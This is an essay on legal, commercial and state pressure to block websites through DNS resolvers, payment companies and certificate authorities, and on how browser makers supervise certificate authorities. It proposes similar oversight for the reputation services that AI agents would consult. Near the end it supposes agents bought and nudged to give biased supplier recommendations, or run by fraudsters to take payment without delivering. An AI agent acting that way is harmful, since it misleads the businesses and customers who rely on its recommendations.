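Quad9, a Swiss non-profit, runs a domain-name service called a resolver. Sony Music complained that the resolver led people to canna.to, which had links to illegal copies of an Evanescence album. In May 2021 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered Quad9 to stop resolving the name for users in Germany, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judges left open whether resolvers in general should have to check copyright complaints. But they wrote in the order, which the Zurich District Court (2021) served on Quad9, that Quad9 should have to check them because it advertised that it protected users from dangerous sites.

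Sony had tried to reach people more directly involved in the piracy. The site listed no owner, its hosting company did not reply, and the service that stored the files had ignored almost 8,000 deletion requests from Sony's contractor.

The Hamburg court refused to lift the order that November (Quad9, 2021). On 1 March 2023 the Leipzig Regional Court (2023) went further and held Quad9 liable as if it had infringed the copyright itself. It too cited the malware filter as evidence that Quad9 could block the site. Quad9 objected that its system was not designed to block a name in only one country, but the court thought a worldwide block would do no harm because nobody anywhere had a legitimate interest in the site.

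Quad9 had paid to adapt its system so that the Hamburg block applied only in Germany, according to *Quad9 website blocking* by GFF, a German civil-liberties group that supported Quad9's defence. After the Leipzig ruling, Quad9 (2023) said it had no choice but to block the site everywhere. Quad9 estimated in court that its resolver had 0.159% of German usage, compared with 16.79% for Google's. The block could therefore do little about piracy in Germany, although it applied to Quad9's users worldwide.

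In December 2023 the Dresden Higher Regional Court reversed the Leipzig ruling. It held that a resolver does not play a central role in the infringement and has the same legal protection as an internet access provider. It also found that Sony had not done enough to pursue the hosting company. Quad9 removed the blocks, but noted that a court could still order blocking as a last resort, and that winning had taken a great deal of money and time.

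French courts have since been much more willing to order such blocks. Under Article L. 333-10 of France's Sports Code, a broadcaster can seek measures against anyone who can help stop pirate streams, whether or not they are to blame. In 2024 the broadcaster Canal+ used it to obtain orders against the resolvers of Google, Cloudflare and Cisco. *Canal+ welcomes Paris Court anti-piracy DNS ruling* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal upheld this kind of blocking on 27 March 2026.

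Techdirt's *France Keeps Breaking the Internet to Stop Piracy* (2026), which strongly criticises the ruling, describes the court's reasoning. Cisco had estimated that blocking sites for French users alone would take 64 person-weeks of engineering. The court found no objective evidence for this estimate and noted that Cisco already sold filtering to businesses. Cisco had by then withdrawn its resolver, OpenDNS, from France.

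The French orders also cover Google's resolver, which is not a security filter, so an operator can't escape them just by declining to block malware. Running a security filter mainly weakens an operator's argument that blocking would be too difficult or expensive. The operator of a reputation service would find that argument even harder to make, because the service exists to block.

Google objected that users could easily switch to another resolver. The court replied that people can get around any filter and that this does not make filters useless. An agent's user may be unable to switch reputation services, because the developer chooses the service and the user may not know which one it is. Blocking through agents could therefore be harder to avoid than blocking through a resolver, and more attractive to rights holders.

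On 17 April 2026 the Paris Judicial Court issued 18 orders to protect broadcasts of Formula 1 and MotoGP races. TorrentFreak's *EU-Funded DNS Provider Must Block Pirate Sites, French Court Rules* reports that Quad9 and DNS4EU, a European resolver, offered no defence. In TorrentFreak's *DNS Provider Quad9 Sees Piracy Blocking Orders as “Existential Threat”*, Quad9 says that small operators can't bear such demands indefinitely. DNS4EU applies the French blocks worldwide, although the court required them only in France.

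If 30 countries each ordered such an operator to block 100 different sites, every user would lose 3,000 sites, although no country had banned more than 100.

Judges sometimes ask for evidence. In 2025 a French court rejected several blocking requests because the rights holders had not proved piracy, according to TorrentFreak's *Wrong Logo, No Piracy Proof*. But a court may not examine every site that an order eventually covers. DWF's *Newsletter Tech / Data* (2026) explains that a further appeal ruling, on 13 May 2026, allowed orders to extend, under the supervision of the media regulator Arcom, to sites that nobody had yet identified.

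### Campaigners and payment companies

Private pressure can work faster than a court. On 11 July 2025 the campaign group Collective Shout published a letter asking PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies to stop serving platforms that hosted games about rape, incest or child sexual abuse. Four days later Steam, the PC games shop run by Valve, banned "certain kinds of adult content", and on 23 July the independent games shop itch.io delisted everything marked as adult, according to 404 Media. GameGrin puts the number of games removed from Steam at 500.

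Itch.io had already banned *No Mercy*, the game that prompted the campaign, in April. Its *Update on NSFW content* (2025) says payment companies had begun to scrutinise its catalogue, and that it responded by hiding all adult works from its browsing and search pages. This went well beyond the subjects in the letter. Itch.io began restoring adult works on 31 July. In a statement quoted in Otaku USA's *itch.io Shares Partial List of Themes Now Banned from Video Games*, it said it was too small to push back much, and that losing PayPal or Stripe would hurt every creator on the site.

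Mastercard denied responsibility in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), saying that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allows "all lawful purchases". It added that merchants must have controls to prevent unlawful purchases, including those of illegal adult content.

Valve gave a different account. It said it had asked to speak to Mastercard directly, but Mastercard had dealt only with payment processors and their banks. Valve told the processors that it tried to sell only legal games, but they rejected this, citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand. The rule covers illegal transactions and any others that Mastercard judges might damage its reputation, according to Spilled.gg's *Valve reveals payment processors used Mastercard rules to force Steam content restrictions*.

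Both statements could be true. Mastercard may never have examined a game, and the processors may have applied its rule more strictly than Mastercard would have. The developer of a removed game then has nobody to appeal to, because Valve blames the processors, the processors cite Mastercard, and Mastercard says it required nothing.

Card companies had used the same power against sellers of pirated software, with far less controversy. Campaigners could pressure a reputation service directly, by asking it to add a lawful shop to its blocklist, or through the payment company that handles its fees. A small service that sells verdicts at one cent a call would be in much the same position as itch.io.

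### States

France has also used resolvers to enforce sanctions. In July 2025 Arcom gave Cloudflare 72 hours to stop its resolver from leading French users to 19 addresses that carried material from sanctioned Russian media. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, upheld the order on 15 July 2026. According to EU DisinfoLab (2026), the court reasoned partly that the burden could not be excessive because Cloudflare already offered free blocking of malware and some pornography. EU DisinfoLab, which studies disinformation, finds this unconvincing. Users have no reason to evade a malware filter, but some want to read the sanctioned sites.

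Sanctions can cut websites off from the certificates they need. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several Western certificate authorities stopped serving Russian customers, and some sanctioned banks lost their certificates. Russia's digital ministry responded by creating its own root certificate, which a browser has to trust before it will accept certificates issued under it. The Russian-made Yandex and Atom browsers accepted the root, but Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge did not, so customers of the affected banks had to change browsers, install the root themselves or put up with warnings.

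Whoever controls a trusted root can create a convincing certificate for any website, so installing the Russian state's root gave the state the technical means to impersonate sites and read people's traffic, though this doesn't show that it has done so. Withdrawing certificates was meant to put pressure on Russia, but it also gave ordinary Russians a reason to trust a less independent authority. A country whose shops disappeared from a foreign reputation service might similarly require agents to use a national one.

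In July 2019 Kazakhstan openly tried to intercept traffic by having internet providers tell customers to install a government root certificate. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that the system was intercepting connections to 37 domains, including Google, Facebook and Twitter. The government suspended the system in August, and Google, Mozilla and Apple then made their browsers reject the certificate even for users who had installed it. When Kazakhstan tried again with a new certificate in December 2020, the three companies and Microsoft blocked that one too.

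A concentrated market made this refusal possible, since a few companies could protect almost everyone in the country. But Kazakhstan is a small market for all of them. It would be much harder to refuse a government that could fine them heavily or cut them off from a large share of their customers.

The European Union's dispute with browser makers was about pressure to accept certificate providers rather than block them. The revised Article 45 of the eIDAS regulation requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from providers that EU countries have approved, and to show users the identity of the site's owner. In November 2023, more than 500 researchers warned in an open letter that the draft could force browsers to trust a provider that a government had misused for surveillance. Supporters replied that the certificates were meant to tell people who was behind a website, not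 to intercept traffic.

The final text, adopted in 2024, met some of these objections. Browser makers can choose how they secure connections, and they can act against a certificate if they have substantiated security concerns. But they must report this to the authorities, and if an investigation leaves the certificate's approval in place, the supervisor will ask them to end their measures. The dispute was therefore partly about who makes the final decision when a browser maker and a government disagree about security.

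No country appears to have a general requirement that agents register before using the web. China comes close in one respect, since providers of public AI services that could influence opinion must file their algorithms with the internet regulator. That rule governs whether a company may offer the service, not which websites its agents may visit. Signed requests would make a general registration requirement easy to enforce, because a government could keep a register of approved keys and order websites to refuse any agent whose key was not on it.

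### The operator's own interests

An operator can also have its own reasons to block. Cloudflare rates the bots and agents that visit its customers' sites, and is building tools to charge them. On 1 July 2026 it opened a waiting list for a product that will let customers set a price for any web page, dataset or software tool behind its network. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) gives examples such as a few cents for a web search. Cloudflare will check that the agent has paid before letting the request through.

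Hogg and Hwang described the conflict of interest a year earlier, when Cloudflare's plans covered only AI crawlers. They asked whether a new crawler that competed with one of Cloudflare's partners might "conveniently end up on the block list". Payments add a second conflict of interest. If unpaid access became harder for agents with low ratings, their developers would have more reason to pay, which would make Cloudflare's payment system more valuable even if Cloudflare took no commission.

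Cloudflare responds that site owners set the rules. They decide whether to charge, how much, and which kinds of bot to admit, using the separate controls that Cloudflare introduced on the same day as the payment product. This is a good answer to the criticism that Cloudflare imposes prices. It is a weaker answer on ratings because Cloudflare still decides which bots belong in each category, as in the dispute over signed agents.

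Hogg and Hwang raise the possibility of abuse but give no example of it, and Cloudflare would risk losing customers if it manipulated its ratings. An auditor could look for bias by comparing paying and non-paying agents that break websites' rules equally often. If 60 of 100 paying agents were in the highest trust band but only 30 of 100 non-paying agents were, Cloudflare would have to explain the difference. The cause might be innocent, such as paying agents identifying themselves more reliably.

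### Why Let's Encrypt stopped checking websites

Some organisations have avoided this kind of power. Before Let's Encrypt, the non-profit certificate authority, began issuing certificates to the public, people asked how it would avoid giving them to phishing sites. Aas (2015) argued in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that this was not a certificate authority's job. The certificates Let's Encrypt planned to issue would show only that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain. A certificate authority sees little of a site's content, which can change long before a certificate expires. Criminals can also go to another authority if one refuses them.

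Aas was most concerned about mistakes. Every website was coming to need encryption, so a site without a certificate would soon be barely usable. If certificate authorities judged content, they would become "gatekeepers for online speech and presence", and their mistakes would amount to censorship.

Let's Encrypt nevertheless checked applicants against Google Safe Browsing at first, because many people were uncomfortable with certificate authorities making no effort. A single Google listing could therefore drive away a site's visitors and block its next certificate. The error that AC quotes in *Domain Safety Check Services*, from a request made for a customer, attributed the judgement only to "a third-party API" and did not name Google. In *Google and Certbot (Letsencrypt)* (2018), a website owner reported that some of his certificates lapsed for a day after what he believed was a mistaken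 listing. The lapse was partly his own fault because he had put off renewing them, but he worried that the invalid certificates would make his sites look even more suspicious.

On 10 January 2019, Let's Encrypt stopped checking Google Safe Browsing. *Let's Encrypt No Longer Checking Google Safe Browsing* gives the main reason, that its certificates exist only to secure the connection between a site and its visitors. Let's Encrypt could not accurately judge whether a site's content was safe.

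The security company Netcraft argued in 2017 that misuse on such a scale, which certificate authorities could combat automatically, justified reconsidering this position. In the first quarter of that year it blocked 19,700 entire phishing sites that had valid certificates, and 61% of them, about 12,000, had certificates from Let's Encrypt. But Let's Encrypt was checking Safe Browsing throughout that period. Certificates were therefore useful to criminals, and a check at the time of issue missed many phishing sites.

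Let's Encrypt could drop the check with little loss of safety because most browsers consult Safe Browsing or a similar list anyway. A reputation service has to judge some content, but it can publish a narrow purpose, such as listing only malware, phishing and attacks on agents. The operator would still have to obey court orders, but it would have a consistent reason to turn down requests that have no legal force, and customers could see when it had made an exception.

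### Persuasion and coercion in American law

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what officials may do to get a private company to block someone's speech. The Supreme Court restated this limit in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* in May 2024. After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, then New York's chief regulator of banks and insurers, publicly urged those companies to reconsider their ties with gun groups. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she had also privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with such groups.

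The court unanimously allowed the NRA's claim to proceed. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they may not threaten to use government power against those companies in order to punish or suppress the group's speech. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering the whole context, would understand the official's conduct as such a threat. Courts look in particular at:

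- the official's wording and tone
- whether the official has power over the company
- whether the company took the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned harmful consequences

None of these is decisive alone. The court assumed that the NRA's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and did not find that Vullo had made the threat. An appeals court held in 2025 that she was immune from damages in any case.

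An official who thinks a website is spreading false claims about a vaccine may send a reputation service the evidence and ask it to review the site. If the official also oversees the service operator's government contracts and says their renewal will depend on its cooperation, the request probably becomes coercion. An offer to overlook a violation can also be coercive, as the alleged conversation with Lloyd's illustrates.

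The rule does not apply to a private campaign such as Collective Shout's, or to a card company enforcing its own terms, unless officials are behind it. A website's owner also has to show that the pressure led to the block. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court rejected their case because they had not shown a sufficient link between the officials' pressure and restrictions on their own posts. An owner who does not know why a reputation service listed a site would find such a link even harder to show.

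### Warning signs

The clearest sign of outside pressure is an entry that has nothing to do with security. A reviewer can check 200 random blocklist entries for malware, phishing or another technical danger. If four entries show no such danger this year and 30 show none next year, the operator has either become much less accurate or started to block for other reasons. Entries about copyright, sanctions or reputation should have their own labels, so that a developer can follow the malware verdicts and decide separately about the rest. Vague categories such as "harmful" or "brand risk" are especially suspect because almost anything can fit them.

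Secret entries are harder to detect. In Germany, internet providers and rights holders jointly run CUII, which recommends sites for the providers to block without a court order. GFF learned only through freedom of information requests that CUII's members planned to block at least 170 websites. Security lists can also be difficult to inspect. For example, a downloaded copy of Google's list contains only hash prefixes.

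A court may forbid an operator from discussing an order, but the operator can usually still publish how many demands it received, which countries and kinds of organisation they came from, and how many it obeyed. DNS4EU says it discloses every domain it blocks under a legal order and shows a notice to people who try to visit one. An agent would need the same notice in a form it could read and pass on to the user.

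Unexplained differences between countries are the easiest sign to test for. An auditor can look up the same 1,000 addresses from ten countries every week, and should also compare the answers that different developers' agents receive. A difference can be justified. Quad9's first block applied only in Germany because the order behind it covered only Germany, which was fairer to users elsewhere than a worldwide block. The operator should be able to name the law or order behind each difference. An auditor who finds no differences should still check why addresses are blocked, since an operator that applies one country's orders worldwide, as DNS4EU does, will give the same answers everywhere.

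## Holding the operator to account, with certificate authorities as the model

Anyone who discovers that an operator is blocking harmless sites, or blocking sites for the wrong reasons, needs a way to make it stop. Browser makers already hold certificate authorities to account by setting conditions for trusting them and sometimes withdrawing that trust, because a careless authority can let criminals impersonate any site on the web. Agent developers could supervise reputation services in a similar way, although the comparison has some serious weaknesses.

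### How browser makers supervise certificate authorities

A browser comes with a list of root certificates, each belonging to an authority that the browser's maker trusts. The authority uses its root to approve intermediate certificates, which it then uses to sign certificates for individual websites. If the browser maker removes the root, visitors to those websites see a full-page warning. Roughly a hundred organisations are trusted by every major browser, according to Mithun MK's *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm, became part of the internet's trust list* (2026).

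Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each run a root programme to decide which authorities to trust. The programmes share a set of written rules, the Baseline Requirements, which browser makers and authorities agree on in an industry group. No single company can exempt an authority from these rules, but each programme can add its own. For example, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) limits the age of a root's key to 15 years.

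Independent auditors examine each certificate authority every year. When an authority breaks a rule, it must explain publicly what went wrong and how it will prevent a repeat. Mozilla hosts these incident reports on its public bug tracker, where outsiders can question the authority. By 10 November 2026, 124 people were following *eMudhra* (2026), Mozilla's ticket about an Indian authority that had created insecure keys.

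Google can remove a root or limit which of its certificates Chrome accepts. It judges whether the root's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it, and it measures value mainly by how much real websites use the root. A small authority is therefore easier to remove than a large one with the same faults. Some removals are routine maintenance rather than punishment. *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes* (Wilson, 2026) describes maintenance changes by Mozilla that included retiring older roots.

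### DigiNotar, removed within days

In 2011, attackers used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue themselves certificates for other people's websites, including Google's. On 29 August, Mozilla announced that it was removing DigiNotar's root certificate. Mozilla (2011) told affected websites to find another supplier and gave them no transition period.

Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar. DigiNotar had found and revoked some of the fraudulent certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own site. Nobody knew how many more there were, because the attackers had issued some without proper records. And people had reported seeing the certificates in use. By then DigiNotar had confirmed more than 200 fraudulent certificates, and Infosecurity Magazine later put the total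 above 500.

The Dutch government said the certificates DigiNotar had issued for government sites were safe, and Mozilla at first exempted them at the government's request. The government withdrew that assurance after an audit, and Mozilla ended the exemption within days.

Another authority, Comodo, had also issued fraudulent certificates that year, but Mozilla continued to trust it. Mozilla explained that Comodo had detected and contained the problem and reported it immediately. Some readers thought this too lenient, but another replied that removing Comodo would only teach authorities to hide their mistakes. A supervisor of reputation services would have the same reason to punish concealment more severely than error.

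Another reader objected that Mozilla was acting as "Judge, Jury and Executioner" and hurting DigiNotar's innocent customers. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla answered that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. He regretted the harm to customers but saw no other remedy, because Mozilla did not know which certificates to block.

### Symantec, removed over more than a year

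Symantec was much larger, with brands including VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL, so removing it overnight would have broken a large number of websites. It had already had an incident in 2015. In January 2017, a post on a Mozilla mailing list drew attention to some questionable certificates it had issued. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that the investigation found Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations.

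Google's first proposal was to lower the maximum age of Symantec certificates with each new version of Chrome. SANS Internet Storm Center lists limits of 33, 27 and 21 months for three successive versions. After months of public debate, Google settled on a slower plan, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes as the result of a consensus among browser makers:

1. Chrome would reject certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017.
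2. From April 2018, it would also reject those issued before June 2016, which Google considered the riskiest.
3. From October 2018, it would reject all the rest, starting with a small percentage of users and reaching everyone over several weeks.

Symantec meanwhile sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, which issued replacements from new systems. Websites could also switch to any other trusted authority.

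### Entrust and the removals since

Entrust lost Chrome's trust in 2024 without any known break-in. *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024) cited six months of worrying incident reports. Google (2024) described six years of broken rules and unkept promises to improve. Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued from 12 November, but those issued earlier would work until they expired. Apple and Mozilla set cut-offs later the same month, according to DigiCert, which was competing for Entrust's customers.

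Google did the same to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary in 2025. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives its reasons in almost the same words as the Entrust announcement. It does not list the individual faults, so readers have to look for those in the public incident reports.

The eMudhra case began on Saturday 17 October 2026, when a researcher known as Wayne reported that he had obtained the private keys of eight of the company's intermediate certificates. As proof, he had signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each key. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that eMudhra had generated the keys with too little randomness, so anyone could work them out and impersonate any website. Mozilla blocked the intermediates in Firefox within three hours of receiving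 the report, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*.

Mozilla and Google then removed the root above those intermediates. eMudhra (2026) announced on 22 October that it would leave the global website-certificate business. EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) reports that eMudhra said the business brought in only about 1% of its revenue. In November, Google also set a cut-off for eMudhra's other root. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) says that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the known weak keys.

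The table counts the notice that websites received from each public announcement, using Mozilla's dates for DigiNotar and Chrome's for the others:

| Authority | Notice before the browser rejected new certificates | What happened to existing certificates |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | None | Stopped working almost at once |
| Symantec, 2017–18 | 81 days | Stopped working in two stages, after about 7 and 13 months |
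| Entrust, 2024 | 138 days | Worked until they expired |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | 63 days | Worked until they expired |
| eMudhra, first root, 2026 | About a week | Stopped working when Chrome removed the root |
| eMudhra, second root, 2026 | About 12 days | Chrome set no earlier end date |

### Punishing an authority without breaking its customers' sites

Suppose an authority has issued one-year certificates to a million websites, with renewals spread evenly over the year. If browsers removed its root tomorrow, all million sites would stop working properly. If they instead rejected only certificates issued from tomorrow on, no existing certificate would fail, and about 83,000 websites a month would switch to a competitor when they needed to renew. The authority would lose its new business at once, while most of its customers would have months to move.

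Rejecting only new certificates makes the threat of distrust credible even against a large authority, which might otherwise assume that no browser maker would dare to act. This approach is suitable when an authority has been careless but its existing certificates are probably sound. It would have been useless against DigiNotar, because the fraudulent certificates already existed.

One reader of Mozilla's 2011 announcement had suggested blocking certificates by date, so that browsers could partly punish authorities too big to remove. Another asked whether the dates could be forged. An authority sets the start date on its own certificates, so a dishonest one could backdate new certificates to get round the cut-off. Since the Entrust case, Chrome has instead used a timestamp from a public log.

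Phasing works less well when browser makers disagree. Chrome and Firefox planned to keep accepting existing certificates under eMudhra's second root, but Microsoft scheduled a complete removal for 16 November, according to anoni.net's *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline for the G1 root* (2026). A public website has to work in every major browser, so its owner has to replace the certificate by the earliest cutoff date.

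Some eMudhra customers appear to have had to move twice. The company first moved American customers with about 30,800 certificates from the removed root to its other root. Those customers apparently included InCommon, which supplies certificates to American universities. InCommon then told the universities to replace affected certificates with ones from a different authority by the end of 16 November. Users also reported that two Indian government sites would not load in Firefox, and Mozilla linked those reports to the eMudhra ticket.

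### How Certificate Transparency works

The log that supplies these timestamps is part of Certificate Transparency, a system that lets anyone see which certificates an authority has issued. Without it, the owner of a website might never learn that an authority had given someone else a certificate for the same name. The process has five steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several public logs, which different organisations run.
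2. Each log returns a signed timestamp. This is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority includes the timestamps in the finished certificate. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without them.
4. The log adds the certificate to the end of its list and publishes a signed fingerprint of the entire list. It may never change or remove an entry.
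5. Independent monitors read the new entries and alert website owners to certificates they did not request. They can also check that the log has kept its promises.

The fingerprint comes from a Merkle tree, a structure that combines the fingerprints of individual entries in pairs until only one remains. With this structure, the log's operator can prove that the log contains a certificate without sending the whole list.

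In this example, a log has eight entries, and the third is the ink shop's certificate. Real logs combine fingerprints with SHA-256, the hash function that Safe Browsing uses for addresses, but the example uses a simpler rule. It multiplies the left fingerprint by 3 and the right one by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. The first pair, 12 and 45, gives 36 + 315 = 351, which becomes 51.

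```
Entry              1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8
Fingerprint       12   45   17   83   30   66   91   25
Pairs               51        32        52        48
Groups of four           77                  92
Whole log                          75
```

The log has published and signed the number 75. To prove that it contains the shop's certificate, it needs to send only three numbers: 83, 51 and 92. Anyone who has the certificate can calculate its fingerprint, 17, and do the rest:

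- 17 and 83 give 51 + 581 = 632, which becomes 32.
- 51 and 32 give 153 + 224 = 377, which becomes 77.
- 77 and 92 give 231 + 644 = 875, which becomes 75.

The answer matches the published number, so the certificate is in the log. If someone had altered the certificate so that its fingerprint was 18, the same steps would end in 38 and the proof would fail. A forger could easily find other numbers that satisfy the toy rule, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

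The number of fingerprints in a proof grows very slowly with the size of the log. A proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30, which take up less than a kilobyte.

Monitors can also use the tree to verify that earlier entries in the log haven't changed. When the log had only four entries, its published fingerprint was 77. A monitor that kept that number needs just one more, 92, to calculate the current fingerprint, 75, and confirm that the first four entries are unchanged. A dishonest operator could still show different lists to different people, so monitors have to compare the signed fingerprints they receive.

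The eMudhra case showed the value of such a record. The weak keys had existed since April 2025, but the logs contained no website certificates signed with them. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) concludes that attackers could not have used the keys against browsers that require logging, such as Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari.

Much other software doesn't require it. Programming tools such as Python, Node.js and curl often rely on copied lists of trusted roots and needed their own updates. Apple did not fix the command-line tools on Macs until 9 November, more than three weeks after Wayne's report. Many agents fetch pages with tools like these, so they can be less protected than a person using a browser.

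### Duties for the operators of reputation services

Agent developers would have the role that browser makers have with certificate authorities. The largest developers could agree on common rules for operators and obey an operator's verdicts only if it complied. Operators want their verdicts to count, so they would have some incentive to comply.

The central duty would be to log each new or changed verdict. Logging every lookup would be unnecessary and would expose what users were doing. An entry for the ink shop might look like this:

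```
Item:             shop.example.com/ink/black.html
Verdict:          malicious (previously clean)
Time:             4 December 2026, 09:12 UTC
Reason:           imitates a bank's login page
Item version:     fingerprint of the page as scanned
Scanner version:  model 7.2, rules of 1 December
Source:           operator's own scan
```

The time would help an investigator detect copying, and a publisher such as iret77 could use the item version to see which release a label applied to. If hundreds of mistakes appeared after an update, the scanner version would help identify the cause.

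Agents could refuse to obey a verdict unless it came with a log's signed promise to record it, just as browsers reject unlogged certificates. An operator then couldn't block a site or give one developer's agents a different answer without leaving evidence. Researchers would also have a record that the operator couldn't withdraw, whereas some of the ClawHub data was withdrawn during Xiong and Zhang's study.

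A log can't show which harmful items the operator never noticed, so developers would need other duties too:

- **Error rates.** The operator publishes its rates of false positives and missed threats for each type of item.
- **Auditors.** Every year, outside auditors test a random sample and inspect the evidence behind the verdicts. Certificate authorities choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient, so developers should choose these auditors and charge the operator.
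- **Incident reports.** After a serious failure, such as a bug that lists hundreds of harmless sites, the operator explains the cause in public and answers questions.

An operator that repeatedly broke the rules would lose trust in stages. For skills, agent developers could closely follow the browser makers' method. They might announce on 1 March that their agents will ignore any approval a registry logs on or after 1 June. Skill authors would then have three months to get their skills approved elsewhere before the cut-off. If each approval lasts 90 days, the last of the old ones would expire at the end of August.

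Web addresses need a different method, because phishing sites are so short-lived that a list without new entries would soon be nearly useless. Developers could instead weaken the effect of each verdict in stages, first replacing a block with a restriction such as read-only access, and later ignoring the verdict entirely.

They could also copy Chrome's gradual removal of Symantec and begin with a small share of agents. Suppose a developer with a million agents moves 1% of them from Alder to another service. If harmful visits by that group rise from 150 to 240 a month, moving all the agents would add about 9,000 a month. The developer would then have good reason to keep Alder, despite its faults, until it finds a better replacement.

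### Where the comparison breaks down

A browser maker can remove a certificate authority without losing any protection, because websites can get equivalent certificates elsewhere, but an agent developer that drops a reputation service loses any warnings that only that service provided. Agent developers will therefore be more reluctant to act than browser makers, particularly if the service is good at finding threats but careless about mistakes.

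#### A reputation is an opinion

A certificate authority can test whether someone controls a domain, for instance by asking them to place a file on the site, but deciding whether a skill is suspicious takes judgement. The three scanners in Xiong and Zhang's study gave different verdicts on 38% of the skills they had all assessed (23,702 of 61,990). A supervisor that punished services for every disputed verdict would soon drive them all out or push them all towards the same verdicts.

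But a supervisor can still check whether the operator logged a verdict, kept the evidence and answered an appeal on time, none of which requires agreement about the skill. Google likewise removed Entrust over broken rules and unkept promises, without any known case of fraud. Error rates would need more tolerance, so a developer might act only if independent reviewers consistently found far more errors than the operator had reported.

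#### The ink shop cannot change its rater

A website can switch certificate authorities without the old one's permission, as Entrust's customers could. But the ink shop never chose Alder and can't opt out of its verdicts. Competition among operators will make them attentive to developers, who choose the service, but not necessarily to shops. Site owners therefore have the least influence over the operator, even though they have the strongest interest in avoiding false positives. Developers could partly correct this by giving site owners a formal right to file complaints with the supervisors, who would have to answer in public.

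#### Open logs can help attackers

A criminal who reads the log learns when a phishing site has been discovered and can move to a new address. Criminals can already look up their own sites, which limits the harm, but a complete log would also let them study every other criminal's mistakes.

Operators could reduce the problem by logging a fingerprint of each entry immediately and publishing the full text 30 days later. Anyone could then confirm that the operator had not changed the entry. The fingerprint would have to include a secret random number, or attackers could guess the contents and test their guesses. The site's owner should still receive the reason at once.

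A permanent log can also be unfair to the innocent. If Alder lists the ink shop by mistake, it can add a correction but can't delete the entry. Software that reads the log must use the latest entry and show the word "error" as prominently as the original accusation.

#### The supervisor is also an operator

Google runs both Chrome's root programme and Safe Browsing. If agent developers took over the browser makers' role, Google would be among the most important of them, because it makes the agent in Chrome. It would then be helping to judge its own service and that service's competitors.

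Google already has this conflict with certificates, since it runs both a root programme and a certificate authority. Other browser makers limit the danger by deciding for themselves whether to trust Google's certificate authority, and Google can't exempt itself from the common rules. Reputation services would need similar safeguards. Developers with a competing service should not take part in decisions about an operator, and at least some of the supervisors should not sell agents or verdicts.

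Even independent supervisors would have little financial leverage over Google. DigiNotar depended on selling certificates and went bankrupt in September 2011, but Safe Browsing is free for non-commercial use, so Google would lose little revenue if those users left. A regulator that could inspect the service and impose fines might have more influence.

### GoDaddy's case for building on domain names

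In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Jared Sine (2026) argues that the internet already has a blueprint for trust between agents. Sine is chief strategy and legal officer at GoDaddy, which sells domain names. He says the Domain Name System, which connects names such as Amazon.com to the right servers, gave businesses lasting identities that people could learn to trust. He argues that agents need the same thing and that an open standard called Agent Name Service could provide it.

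The standard is meant to let a business check who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether either has changed. Sine imagines a company that uses an agent to compare suppliers. One supplier buys the agent, keeps its name and nudges it towards recommending the supplier's own products. Without a shared record of ownership, the company may never notice. He warns that if each technology company builds its own identity system, agents will work best with that company's preferred partners.

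GoDaddy has a commercial interest in this solution. It contributed to Agent Name Service, as Fortune discloses beside the article, and could sell more names if every agent needed one. The standard is now a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, which should make it harder for GoDaddy to control. Sine's case for an open system is reasonable and has much in common with the critics' case against Cloudflare's list of signed agents.

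But the web needed more than domain names to be trustworthy. A browser also needs a certificate to confirm that it has reached the real Amazon.com, and someone with the eMudhra keys could have defeated that check in software that doesn't require certificates to be logged. The blueprint therefore has to include supervising whoever vouches for the names.

Verifying an agent's identity also reveals little about its conduct, as with the signatures that Cloudflare checks. A fraudster can register an ink-buying agent under its own name, with its true owner and unaltered software, and the agent would pass every check that Sine describes. The fraudster could still keep customers' money without sending any ink. In Sine's example, the record would show the new owner but not the biased recommendations. To find the bias, someone would still have to compare the agent's choices with the prices and quality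 on offer, which is a job for a reputation service.

Identity makes a reputation service more useful, because a bad record can follow an agent only if the agent keeps its name. If a new name costs $10 and a fraudster can take $500 before the first complaint, the fraudster can just buy another name. When an agent with a good record is sold, the buyer inherits a reputation it did not earn. The service could use the ownership record to treat the agent as a newcomer again after a sale.

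## Dividing the power among several services

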